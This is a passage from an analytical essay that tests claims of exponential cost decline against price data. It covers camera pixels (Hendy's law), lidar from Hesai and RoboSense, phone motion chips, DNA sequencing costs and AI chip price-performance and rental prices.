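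"Simple" can't just mean easy to make, however, because transistors and memory chips have far higher learning rates than solar modules and come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. As with solar modules, manufacturers make enormous numbers of nearly identical units. Wind turbines are also mass-produced compared with reactors, but the Danish ones in the earlier table had a learning rate of only 5%. Repetition seems to help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee a high learning rate.

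The benefit is also limited to the part that factories mass-produce. A solar installation needs mounting frames, wiring, electronics and labour as well as modules. Researchers often treat the learning rate for modules as global, but the costs of the other parts depend more on national and local conditions. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* reports that modules made up less than half the cost of a complete system by 2016, and that there is limited room for savings on installation. At that share, cutting module prices by a further 20% would reduce the price of a system by less than 10%. Better efficiency still helps reduce the costs of both modules and installation, since a more powerful panel provides more watts for the same installation work.

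### Hendy's law and one company's price list

A pixel is one of the light-measuring points on a camera's image sensor, and a megapixel is a million pixels. Barry Hendy of Kodak Australia calculated how many pixels per dollar Kodak's digital cameras offered at their recommended Australian prices. On a logarithmic scale, the results lay close to a straight line, which he presented in 1998. The line's slope corresponds to the 59% annual growth in pixels per dollar that Seba quotes.

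This is a narrow basis for a law. It covers one manufacturer in one country and uses recommended prices, which can differ from what shops charge. Kodak made many of its cameras for a world market, so a change in the value of the Australian dollar could alter the results even if the technology stayed the same. Each price also included a lens, body, battery and electronics along with the sensor. The record was short, because Kodak had been selling digital cameras only since 1991.

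Other figures suggest that the rate was about right for its time. MathBench's *Growth of technology*, a teaching page from the University of Maryland, states that a dollar bought about 140 pixels in 1994 and 20,000 in 2005, after adjusting for inflation, which is growth of about 57% a year. The page gives no source for these numbers, though, and they may come from a later version of Hendy's chart.

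Wiley (2003), in *Digital Photography*, provides a better check, using launch prices listed by the review site DPReview for cameras from many manufacturers. The fitted curve implied that the price per pixel would fall by a factor of eight or more between 2004 and 2010, bringing a 12-megapixel camera to around $100. A factor of eight in six years means that pixels per dollar grow 41% a year, the same pace as Moore's law. Hendy's rate would give a factor of 16 over the same period.

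Wiley's data had gaps. The list covered only "serious" cameras, and many had no launch price. After 2000, cameras with 640 by 480 pixels became so cheap that DPReview stopped including them, and manufacturers were putting them in key rings, music players and phones. The data therefore left out some of the cheapest pixels on sale. One reader wrote to Wiley in 2005 that the predictions were probably too optimistic, because every technology eventually reaches a point where more money brings no further improvement.

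### Running the rate back to 1975

Seba's Kodak example requires the 59% rate to hold for the thirty years from Steve Sasson's 1975 prototype to 2005. This can be checked against prices from the 1970s.

The prototype was never for sale. Sasson took its lens from a bin of used parts on Kodak's film-camera production floor, he told PetaPixel in *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*. The sensor was a Fairchild chip with 100 rows of 100 pixels, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *1975 Kodak Prototype*. The camera recorded each pixel as a four-bit number, stored the picture in twelve memory chips, and then took about 23 seconds to copy it to cassette tape.

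Electronics (1973) reported that the 100-by-100 chip was of the type used in Fairchild's television camera and was the largest image-sensing array the company had built. Digitalkameramuseum's *Fairchild MV-101 (1973)* gives a list price of $4,000 for that camera, which industrial, medical and military customers used. That is 2.5 pixels per dollar. A bare chip must have cost less than a complete camera, so pixels per dollar for the sensor alone would have been higher.

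The next price is for the Kodak DCS 100, a 1.3-megapixel professional camera from 1991. It cost as much as $25,000, according to IEEE Spectrum. At that price, a dollar bought 52 pixels. The table compares these cameras and MathBench's two figures with the values Hendy's rate implies when projected backwards and forwards from 1994.

| Year | Camera | Pixels per dollar | Implied by growth of 59% a year |
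|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Fairchild MV-101 | 2.5 | 0.008 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS 100 | 52 | 35 |
| 1994 | Early digital camera (MathBench) | 140 | 140 (starting point) |
| 2005 | Digital camera (MathBench) | 20,000 | 23,000 |

The 59% rate fits prices from 1991 to 2005 reasonably well. For 1973, it implies that a 100-by-100-pixel camera should have cost about $1.2 million, roughly 300 times Fairchild's asking price of $4,000. US consumer prices more than tripled between 1973 and 1994, and adjusting for this reduces the error to a factor of about 90. Between the Fairchild camera and the DCS 100, pixels per dollar grew by only about 18% a year, before adjusting for inflation. The 59% rate applies to the years when digital cameras were changing from specialist equipment into a consumer product.

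Seba's own figures can be checked the same way. At 20,000 pixels per dollar, a $100 camera in 2005 had two megapixels. In 1973, two hundred Fairchild cameras had the same number of pixels in total and cost $800,000, or about $3.5 million in 2005 money, compared with Seba's figure of $100 million.

Seba's claim has some support. Two hundred small cameras can't do the job of one two-megapixel camera, and nobody could buy a two-megapixel sensor in 1975 at any price. In 1973 Fairchild was still developing a 500-by-500-pixel array for the US Navy. The MV-101 was also an analogue television camera, and it lacked the circuits that turned Sasson's pictures into numbers. Developing a single digital camera of 2005 quality in 1975 might well have cost many millions. But Hendy calculated pixels per dollar from the prices of finished products, so that measure excludes the cost of inventing something new.

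The error matters more in a forecast. A planner at Kodak who started from Fairchild's 2.5 pixels per dollar and assumed growth of 59% a year would have expected to reach the 2005 level in about 1992, or about 1996 after adjusting for inflation. Both dates are around a decade too early, and an error that large could ruin a company that built factories to meet the forecast.

Hendy's chart would have been much more useful to Kodak in 1998. By then the trend was based on prices from Kodak's own catalogue, and a manager needed to project it only a few years ahead. Kodak's profits peaked in 1999, and the company went bankrupt in 2012.

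### The 2009 argument about megapixels

In July 2009 Ray Maxwell, an electronics engineer, started a debate on the photography site Luminous Landscape with *Why Moore's Law Does Not Apply to Digital Photography*. He had read in an article on the fall of the old camera industry that there was no reason for the trend in digital cameras to stop. Maxwell thought the way light behaves would soon stop it, at least for the number of pixels on a sensor of a given size.

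Light spreads slightly as it passes through the opening in a lens, an effect known as diffraction. Even a perfect lens therefore turns a point of light into a small disc, whose width is about

2.44 × λ × N

where λ is the wavelength of the light and N is the f-number, the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. For green light at f/11, the disc is about 15 thousandths of a millimetre wide. Maxwell's 22-megapixel Canon had pixels about 6.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide, so the disc already covered more than two of them. Dividing the same sensor into smaller pixels would then record the blur in more detail without making the picture any sharper. Maxwell declared the megapixel race over and predicted that no physics expert would buy a 100-megapixel camera with a sensor the size of a 35 mm film frame.

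Nathan Myhrvold, a physicist and former chief technology officer of Microsoft, replied on the same site that he expected to buy one. He accepted that diffraction sets a limit but argued that the limit depends on the lens setting, because a wider opening (a lower f-number) produces a smaller disc. By his figures, a 50-megapixel sensor gives its full benefit at openings as small as f/6.4, a 100-megapixel sensor at f/4.6 and a 275-megapixel sensor at f/2.8. Pixel width shrinks with the square root of the pixel count, so quadrupling the pixels only halves the usable f-number. Many photographers use such wide openings, particularly for sport and wildlife. Extra pixels also help software correct lens faults, and a camera can combine several small pixels into one to reduce noise.

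Myhrvold's other argument was about price. Even if the number of pixels stopped rising, manufacturers could keep making each pixel cheaper and make larger sensors affordable. Diffraction limits how many pixels fit on a sensor, which was Maxwell's subject, but Hendy's law concerns how many pixels a dollar buys, and diffraction doesn't directly limit that.

Maxwell agreed with Myhrvold's analysis but replied that it applied to few photographers. He usually worked at f/8 or f/11 to keep near and distant objects sharp, and he guessed that no more than 5% of the market bought lenses that would benefit from denser sensors. He added that small pixels produce noisier pictures. Because light arrives as individual photons, a pixel that collects n of them has a random error of about √n. A pixel half as wide has a quarter of the area and collects a quarter of the light, which halves its signal-to-noise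 ratio.

Other readers thought both men too cautious. Harold Merklinger photographed a china flower arrangement at a range of lens settings, then sharpened the blurred versions with ordinary software. After sharpening, a picture taken at f/16 looked much like one taken at f/5.6. Sharpening recovered less at f/32, and it always adds noise. Dan Seligson, who had worked at Intel, pointed out that chipmakers were using 193-nanometre light to print features of about 40 nanometres, far finer than the textbook limit. The comparison is of limited help to photographers, because chipmakers control the light source and design the pattern in advance, while photographers have to take the scene as it is.

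Later cameras partly supported both positions. In 2019 Sony released a 61-megapixel camera with a sensor of the size Maxwell had discussed, well past the point at which he thought the race had ended. But the best cameras of this type already had about 24 megapixels in 2009, so pixel counts rose by a factor of only about 2.5 over the decade, or less than 10% a year.

### Watts stayed useful and pixels did not

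Dan Wells, a landscape photographer who joined the exchange, estimated that a modern six-megapixel camera would satisfy 90% of amateurs. His own 24-megapixel Nikon showed its full detail only in prints of about 24 by 36 inches. A 40-megapixel camera would need prints of about 30 by 45 inches, made on a printer the size of an upright piano. Wells also noted that a new three-megapixel camera with interchangeable lenses would cost about as much to make as one with more pixels, because the price of a large sensor depends mainly on its size.

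Pixels per dollar could rise much faster than watts per dollar partly because a manufacturer can double the number of pixels by dividing the same piece of silicon more finely. Pixel counts could grow quickly as long as smaller pixels still improved the pictures. Cutting a solar cell into smaller cells adds no watts, because a module's power depends on how much sunlight falls on it. Better efficiency does add watts, but ordinary silicon cells can convert at most about 29% of sunlight, so most savings have to come from making each square metre more cheaply.

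Meanwhile, cameras were becoming a standard part of phones. IEEE Spectrum notes that image sensors are now so small and cheap that it is almost impossible to buy a phone without one. This made Hendy's measure difficult to apply. A phone has one price for its camera, screen, processor and battery together, so dividing pixels by that price reveals little about the cost of imaging. Phone buyers also care about zoom, video and pictures in poor light, none of which a pixel count measures.

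Electricity customers do not run out of uses for watts in the same way. A household that has enough can sell the surplus, and the next module produces as much power as the last. Halving the price of a watt therefore halves the cost of something people still want, whether the price starts at $10 or at 20 cents. The value of a watt falls somewhat as solar power spreads, because all the modules in a region produce most at midday, which lowers the price of electricity at that hour. Batteries recover part of the loss by storing power for the evening, but the price per watt does not include their cost.

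## Lidar, motion sensors and other sensing devices

No single unit covers every kind of sensor, whereas Hendy could count pixels in digital imaging. The devices also work on unrelated physical principles. A laser scanner times reflected light, a motion chip detects the movement of a tiny piece of silicon, and a DNA sequencer detects chemical reactions, so an advance in one may not help the others.

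### Lidar from $75,000 to $200

Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of laser light and timing their return. A pulse takes one microsecond to reach an object 150 metres away and come back. Repeating the measurement in many directions produces a three-dimensional map of the surroundings.

In 2007 the Californian company Velodyne introduced the HDL-64E, a spinning lidar with 64 lasers that cost about $75,000. Early self-driving cars carried it on their roofs. Velodyne's smaller 16-laser Puck cost $7,999 in 2014, and the company halved that price in January 2018. By 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was selling its ATX lidar to carmakers for about $200 in volume, after a 50% price cut, according to the trade publication Gasgoo.

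The price fell from $75,000 to $200 in 18 years, or about 28% a year, but the two devices do different jobs. The Velodyne HDL-64E scanned in every direction, while an ATX covers only one, so a car needs at least three for all-round vision. Comparing the price of three ATX units with that of one HDL-64E gives a fall of about 24% a year. The fall is steeper per laser channel. Hesai's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* describes a new ATX with up to 256 channels. If that version also sells for $200, the price per channel has dropped from about $1,170 to less than a dollar, or 32% a year.

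The standard lidar is still changing. RoboSense, Hesai's main Chinese rival, told S&P Global that 192 beams was the new baseline for advanced driver assistance in China. It expected Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under limited conditions, to need a main lidar with more than 500 beams.

### Average prices from company accounts

Company accounts are more reliable than quoted prices. Hesai's *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue and cost of sales from 2022 to 2025, and dividing these by shipments gives an average price and cost per lidar. The price is slightly too high because revenue includes some services.

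RoboSense publishes an average price that covers only its driver-assistance lidars. RoboSense's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* gives the price for the first two years, and Quartr's *Robosense Technology (2498) H2 2024 earnings summary* gives it for the third. Costs can be calculated from the profit margins in the same sources. Amounts below are in yuan (RMB), at roughly seven to the dollar.

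| Period | Hesai, revenue per lidar | Hesai, cost per lidar | RoboSense, driver-assistance price | RoboSense, driver-assistance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,900 | 9,100 | 4,300 | 8,700 |
| 2023 | 8,500 | 5,500 | 3,200 | 3,400 |
| 2024 | 4,100 | 2,400 | 2,600 | 2,200 |
| 2025 | 1,900 | 1,100 | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | 1,400 | 850 | about 1,100 | – |

The last row uses the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* from both Hesai and RoboSense. RoboSense's figure is an estimate. Robotics brought in nearly half of the company's RMB958 million in product revenue, which leaves a little over half for 436,600 driver-assistance lidars.

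Hesai's average price halved every year from 2022 to 2025, while RoboSense's driver-assistance price fell by only 22% a year from 2022 to 2024. Part of the gap comes from changes in Hesai's product mix. In 2022, nearly a quarter of the lidars Hesai shipped went to robotaxis and other autonomous vehicles, which use expensive high-performance units. RoboSense's series is narrower, but it doesn't track one fixed product either. The company attributes its 2023 price drop to selling more mass-produced units and fewer costly prototypes.

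The same problem affects learning rates. Renaissance Capital's *Chinese lidar developer Hesai Group files for a $100 million US IPO* puts Hesai's shipments from 2017 to 2022 at just over 103,000. Adding later shipments brings the total to about 2.4 million by the end of 2025, or 4.6 doublings. Over the same period the average price fell by a factor of eight, which gives a learning rate of about 37%.

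RoboSense had delivered more than 100,000 lidars by March 2023, according to CnEVPost's *robosense files for hk listing* (2023), and about 900,000 by the end of 2024. The fall in its driver-assistance price over that period implies a learning rate of about 15%. Extending the calculation to mid-2026, when it had delivered about 2.5 million, raises the rate to about 25%. Because eighteen more months of data change the rate so much, it is a weak basis for a forecast. Hesai's annual figures contain only three yearly changes, too few for Farmer and Lafond's formula to give a finite expected squared error.

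More recent figures suggest that the decline in Hesai's average revenue per lidar has slowed. Its lidar business earned RMB978 million on about 729,700 units in the third quarter of 2026, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. That is about RMB1,340 per lidar, roughly a quarter less than the RMB1,800 or so in the results that Hesai (2025) published a year earlier. In the first half of 2026, the average was 38% lower than the year before. RoboSense's average continued to drop. Gasgoo's *Robotics Nears Half of Revenue as RoboSense Reduces Reliance on Automakers* (2026) gives revenue of RMB673 million and sales of 575,500 lidars, or at most RMB1,170 each.

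### Redesign, scale and competition

IBTimes UK's *LiDAR Maker RoboSense Turns Profitable for the First Time* describes much of the industry as being in a price war for carmakers' contracts. But Hesai's costs fell as fast as its prices, so shrinking margins did not cause most of its price decline. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, was 39% in 2022 and 42% in 2025.

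In 2022, RoboSense sold its driver-assistance lidars for about half of what they cost to make. It still sold them at a small loss in 2023, after which costs dropped below the price. Costs fell by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, more than twice as fast as prices, although a chip shortage had inflated the 2022 costs. A curve based only on RoboSense's prices would therefore miss most of the fall in costs.

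The effect of competition is clearer in 2026. Price equals cost divided by one minus the gross margin, so logarithms can separate the effects of cost and margin, as they did for solar modules. Lower costs account for about nine-tenths of the fall in average revenue per lidar at both companies between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and thinner margins account for the rest. This probably understates the effect of competition, because a price war also pushes manufacturers to develop cheaper designs and bargain harder with suppliers.

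Much of the fall in the average price of lidar came from selling simpler devices. RoboSense's average price in early 2026 was 52% lower than a year before, according to a Deutsche Bank analysis reported by EVMagz. The analysts attributed the drop to blind-spot sensors and lidars for robotic lawn mowers, which cost less than a car's main lidar and made up about half of shipments. Selling more of these devices can lower the average price even if no single product becomes cheaper.

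Redesign lowered the price of the main lidar as well. Early spinning units contained many separate lasers and detectors that workers had to align. Hesai began developing its own lidar chips in 2017, and its fourth-generation design integrates seven key components, including lasers, detectors and signal processors. Gasgoo credits this design with simplifying the product and lowering its cost. At a learning rate of 20%, output would have to double about three times to produce the ATX's 50% price cut.

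The effect of scale is harder to isolate. RoboSense credits economies of scale for part of its improvement in 2023, but the end of the chip shortage also lowered its costs that year. Scale and redesign also depend on each other, since a custom chip is worth developing only if the manufacturer expects to sell it in large numbers. Under Wright's law, the effects of both scale and redesign would be attributed to volume.

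High sales volume doesn't protect manufacturers from rising input prices. RoboSense sold 98% more driver-assistance lidars in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but margins in that business suffered because demand from the AI industry had made components scarcer and more expensive. In this case, growth in AI raised the cost of lidar, another of Seba's exponential technologies.

### Motion chips in phones

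Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure rotation. A phone uses them to rotate the image on its screen, count steps and steady its camera. Manufacturers carve the sensors' moving parts out of silicon by micromachining, which uses the same etching and layering methods as ordinary chip-making. In an accelerometer, a tiny weight hangs on silicon springs. When the phone speeds up, the weight lags and changes the gap between two sets of interlocking fingers, which a circuit detects as a change in stored electric charge.

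Cars were the first large market for motion sensors. In the 1990s, a micromachined accelerometer for triggering airbags cost roughly $5 to $10 and replaced sets of separate parts that cost more than $50 a car. Phones then brought much higher volumes. Manufacturers sold about 300 million smartphones in 2010 and about 1.4 billion in 2015. The research company iSuppli took apart an iPhone 4 in 2010 and estimated that Apple had paid 65 cents for its accelerometer and $2.60 for its gyroscope.

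If the airbag price applies to 1995, accelerometers became 13% to 17% cheaper each year until 2010, slightly faster than solar modules. This estimate is rough because it compares two different products. The airbag chip measured movement along one axis and had to survive for years in a car, while the phone chip measured three axes under easier conditions. The 2010 prices are also outside estimates, because phone makers keep their contracts secret. No public data series tracks the prices buyers actually paid for one specification, so a learning rate for these chips would be little better than a guess.

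The early savings came more clearly from shrinking the chips, because processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many chips it holds. Suppose a wafer 200 mm across costs $1,000 to process. It yields about 7,500 chips of four square millimetres, at 13 cents each, or about 30,000 chips of one square millimetre, at 3 cents each. If packaging and testing add 15 cents in both cases, the cost of the finished sensor drops from 28 to 18 cents. The silicon cost falls by 75%, but the total cost falls by only about 35% and can't go below 15 cents unless packaging and testing also become cheaper.

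Packaging and testing cost more for motion sensors than for many other chips. The moving parts need a sealed cavity, and a gyroscope needs one with very little air in it. The package must not bend the silicon, or the reading will drift. Small variations in manufacturing also make each sensor respond slightly differently, so a machine has to tilt or rotate each one, record the result and store a correction. This calibration takes about as long for a small chip as for a large one. Yole Développement, a market research company, estimated in 2012 that packaging, assembly, testing and calibration made up about 35% to 60% of the cost of micromachined devices. Manufacturers can still reduce these costs by testing many sensors at once or putting an accelerometer and a gyroscope in one package.

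Physics also limits how far the silicon can shrink. Air molecules constantly knock the weight about, which creates a noise in the measured acceleration of about

√(4kTω / mQ)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, ω the weight's natural frequency of vibration, m its mass and Q a measure of how freely it vibrates. Halving the length and width of the weight while keeping its thickness leaves a quarter of the mass and doubles the noise, if the other values stay the same. Small pixels face a similar trade-off.

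### The average price of a sensor

Business presentations often give a single price for all "internet of things" sensors (those in connected household, industrial and other devices), usually showing it falling from $1.30 in 2004 to 38 cents in 2020. The $1.30 comes from a 2014 Goldman Sachs report, which stated that average sensor prices had dropped from that level to 60 cents in ten years. The report used the figure as background to an investment argument and did not list the devices included in the average.

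Goldman's two prices imply a fall of 7.4% a year. Extending that rate for four more years gives 44 cents, the 2018 figure in a Microsoft report on manufacturing, and extending it to 2020 gives 38 cents. The later figures therefore look like projections from Goldman's two prices, and someone who cites the whole series as evidence of a steady exponential decline may only be repeating the assumption used to extend it.

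The average would be hard to interpret even if every point were a real measurement. Suppose a market sells equal numbers of $2 and 20-cent sensors, so the average price is $1.10. If the cheaper type later makes up 90% of sales, the average falls to 38 cents although neither price has changed. Without a list of devices and quantities, the Goldman series cannot show how fast any particular sensor became cheaper. It also gives weak support to Seba, since its 7.4% annual decline is slower than solar power's and below Azhar's threshold for an exponential technology.

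### A sudden break in DNA sequencing

Seba lists DNA sequencing next to sensors, and its cost records are much better than those for lidar or motion chips. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing one human-sized genome at the centres it funded, including labour, chemicals, equipment and overheads. Newer machines read shorter fragments, so NHGRI required them to cover each part of the genome more times. This makes the cost per genome a more consistent measure than the cost per DNA letter.

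| Period | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 35% | 1.6 years |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to October 2015 | $7,700 to $1,250 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,250 to $525 | 12% | 5.3 years |

The break came when the centres switched from Sanger sequencing, which processed DNA fragments in small batches, to machines that read millions of fragments in parallel. This spread the cost of each run across many more fragments. NHGRI dates the change in its figures to January 2008.

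A straight line from the first point to the last on a logarithmic chart gives an average fall in cost of 44% a year. That rate describes none of the four periods well, and it implies a cost of about $260,000 in October 2011, more than 30 times the actual figure. A forecaster who extended the 2001–2007 trend would have predicted a cost of $1.3 million in 2011, about 170 times too high, and one who extended the 2007–2011 trend would have predicted a genome for about $8 in 2015, about 150 times too low.

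The later slowdown may reflect market power as well as technical limits. Illumina came to dominate the supply of sequencing machines and the chemicals they use. A laboratory's recorded costs include its supplier's profit, so they can level off while the supplier's production costs keep falling. In 2022 a new competitor, Ultima Genomics, said it could sequence a genome for $100 in chemicals and other supplies, so the slow decline after 2015 may not be permanent either.

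### Cheaper devices in expensive systems

Phone motion chips have the most in common with solar modules, because factories make them in enormous numbers with the same basic process. But no comparable price record exists for the chips, so the evidence supports only a resemblance in how manufacturers cut costs. Lidar prices have recently fallen much faster than solar module prices did over the long run, but the lidar record is short and the product keeps changing. DNA sequencing has a good cost record and a stable unit of measurement, and its cost did not follow a steady exponential curve.

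None of these curves measures the cost of a working system. A carmaker that buys cheaper lidars may decide to fit more of them. Cars with multiple Hesai lidars typically carry three to six, and *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule* (Yu, 2025) reports an expected value of $500 to $1,000 for the lidars on a Level 3 car. A car with one $200 lidar costs less to equip, even if each lidar on the Level 3 car is just as cheap. Both cars also need wiring, computing power, software and safety tests, which do not get cheaper when lidars do.

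NHGRI's production costs for DNA sequencing exclude most of the work of interpreting the results. A hospital that needs a diagnosis must also pay for that analysis and for specialists to review it, so halving the cost of sequencing cuts the cost of the test by less than half.

The difference is larger when the sensor is only a small part of the system. If a factory pays $200 to install a wireless vibration monitor containing a $1 motion chip, halving the price of the chip saves 0.25% of the total. Similarly, the price of the Nest thermostat, Seba's own example, covers the casing, screen, software, support and the seller's profit as well as the sensors. The first model cost $249 in 2011, and the fourth generation cost $280 in 2024. After inflation, the price fell by about a fifth in 13 years, for a better product.

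## The price of computing hardware for AI

Chips are the part of AI most like solar modules. Factories mass-produce them, each has a price and a rated speed, and analysts can estimate sales. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed to draw images for video games. GPUs perform thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits AI because training and inference consist mostly of multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Nvidia dominates the market, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively.

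### What a dollar of computing buys

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar of chips buys. Analysts usually measure it by dividing a chip's peak speed, in operations per second, by its purchase price. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the chip's 2025 price at $26,000, so a dollar buys about 38 billion operations per second.

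The answer depends heavily on the number format. A 32-bit number is more precise than a 16-bit one but takes more circuitry to multiply. The H100 is about 15 times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses the 32-bit speed and warns that AI training typically runs faster, at lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. This makes chips easier to compare but leaves out a saving. A developer who can switch from 16 to 8 bits without harming the model gets about twice as much work from the same H100.

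Memory speed matters because a chip often has to wait for data. To generate text, it must repeatedly move a language model's parameters from memory to its arithmetic circuits, so memory speed can limit inference more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under US export rules, offers less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar by Epoch AI's measure. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it does better at some kinds of inference than that figure suggests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports the same effect worldwide, where the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

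Few chips run at their peak speed for long. A chip that averages 40% of its peak speed costs 2.5 times as much per useful operation as it would at full speed. Software that raises the average to 50% cuts that cost by a fifth on the same hardware.

The price can also mean either the purchase price or the rental rate. A buyer pays for the chip once and then pays for electricity, cooling and a building, while a renter pays an hourly rate that covers all of these, plus the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. At $2.35 an hour, a typical rate in March 2026, renting an H100 for 15 months costs as much as buying one. Rents respond to supply and demand within weeks, so they are a poor guide to technical progress over short periods.

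### Estimates of the yearly improvement

The figure of roughly 1.3-fold a year comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an Epoch AI analysis of leading data-centre chips. To include the equipment around each chip, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server at the time of the chip's release by eight and adjusts for inflation. An older Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found slower progress among the top GPUs than among those that researchers typically used for machine learning.

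Epoch AI's newer estimate covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. It divides the total computing power sold each quarter by the total spent, so the best-selling chips count most. Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

| Estimate | Yearly gain per dollar | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time |
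|---|---|---|---|
| Top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 26% | 21% | 2.95 years |
| GPUs used in machine-learning research, 2006–2021 | 40% | 28% | 2.07 years |
| Leading data-centre chips with servers (Rahman) | 30% | 23% | 2.6 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 33% | 1.7 years |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 41% | 29% | 2 years |

Rahman's rate is slower than Moore's law. The newer estimate is faster, though its confidence interval includes the Moore's law rate of 41%. All four rates are much faster than the 11% yearly decline for solar modules, but slower than the 39% yearly decline in transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data.

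Part of the difference between 30% and 49% comes from what each estimate counts. The newer one covers only the chip or module, not the server. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is probably less than an outside buyer would pay. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a check with data on 500 whole systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost doubled every year. This implies that performance per dollar rose about 26% a year, close to Rahman's figure.

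The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The H100 offered only about 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, so most of the improvement came from replacing it. Three years of data with only one change of generation can't establish a long-run rate.

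Over a longer period, Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, with the P100 from 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, a 37-fold gain per dollar in about nine years, or again 49% a year. But the P100 came out just before Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks, so the comparison includes a one-time gain. For complete systems over several years, 30% a year is better supported.

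### Output and the implied learning rate

Output has grown much faster than price-performance. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. The earlier table shows cumulative solar output growing by 37% a year.

If cumulative output also grows 2.5-fold a year, Sahal's identity gives the learning rate:

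b = ln 1.3 / ln 2.5 = 0.262 / 0.916 = 0.29

1 − 2^(−0.29) = about 18%

Cumulative output has probably grown faster than that, because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The learning rate depends on which pair of estimates is used:

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Output grows 2.5-fold a year | Output grows 3.3-fold a year |
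|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 14% |
| 49% | 26% | 21% |

The 21% learning rate combines the two estimates whose dates match best. Epoch AI's quarterly sales data give the same rate. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the total computing power sold since the start of 2023 grew about 17-fold, while performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold. A 21% rate is close to the 20% of Swanson's law, but this is weak evidence that AI chips follow solar's curve, because the record is short and a learning rate alone can't show that volume lowers cost.

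The calculation also counts computing power, which can double without doubling the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The average chip was also about 21% more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

Measuring chip output in computing power builds a link between cost and output into the learning rate. If engineers double a chip's speed while its price and the number sold stay the same, the cost per operation halves and the computing power sold doubles. On an experience curve, the saving then appears to come from higher volume, although the factory has made no extra chips. Measuring solar output in watts causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because module efficiency takes decades to double. Rahman reports in *The computational performance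 of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 2.3 years, or grown 36% a year.

Dividing 2.5 by 1.36 suggests that the number of chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. When production is counted in chips, the 18% learning rate becomes 26%, and the 26% rate becomes 36%. Chips also differ in how much silicon they contain, as a Blackwell GPU joins two large pieces and an H100 has one. The learning rates for memory and transistors in the earlier table, 38% and 44%, count bits and transistors, so improvements in design affect both the price per unit and the number of units produced in those curves too.

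### Rents rose in 2026

Rents for AI chips fell in 2025 and then rose, for old and new chips alike. Most of the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as the better Blackwell chips became available, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). If a new chip does twice as much work per dollar, few customers will rent the old one until its price drops to match. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, puts the rise in rents at 15% to 20% between January 2026 and the time of the interview, for chips as old as the A100, the H100's predecessor.

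Two companies' indexes give values for particular dates. The figures for the B200, a Blackwell chip, come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

| Chip and index | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| B200 (SemiAnalysis) | $5.52, September 2026 | $6.62, December 2026 | +20% |
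| B200 (Ornn) | $6.38, September 2026 | $8.92, December 2026 | +40% |

Estimates of GPU rental prices depend on who is measuring and what they measure. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares a transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised rate of $3.53. SemiAnalysis argues that advertised rates often lag behind the market because most customers negotiate contracts privately and providers rarely change their posted prices. It is much clearer that rents are rising. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that in November they rose by a further 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200.

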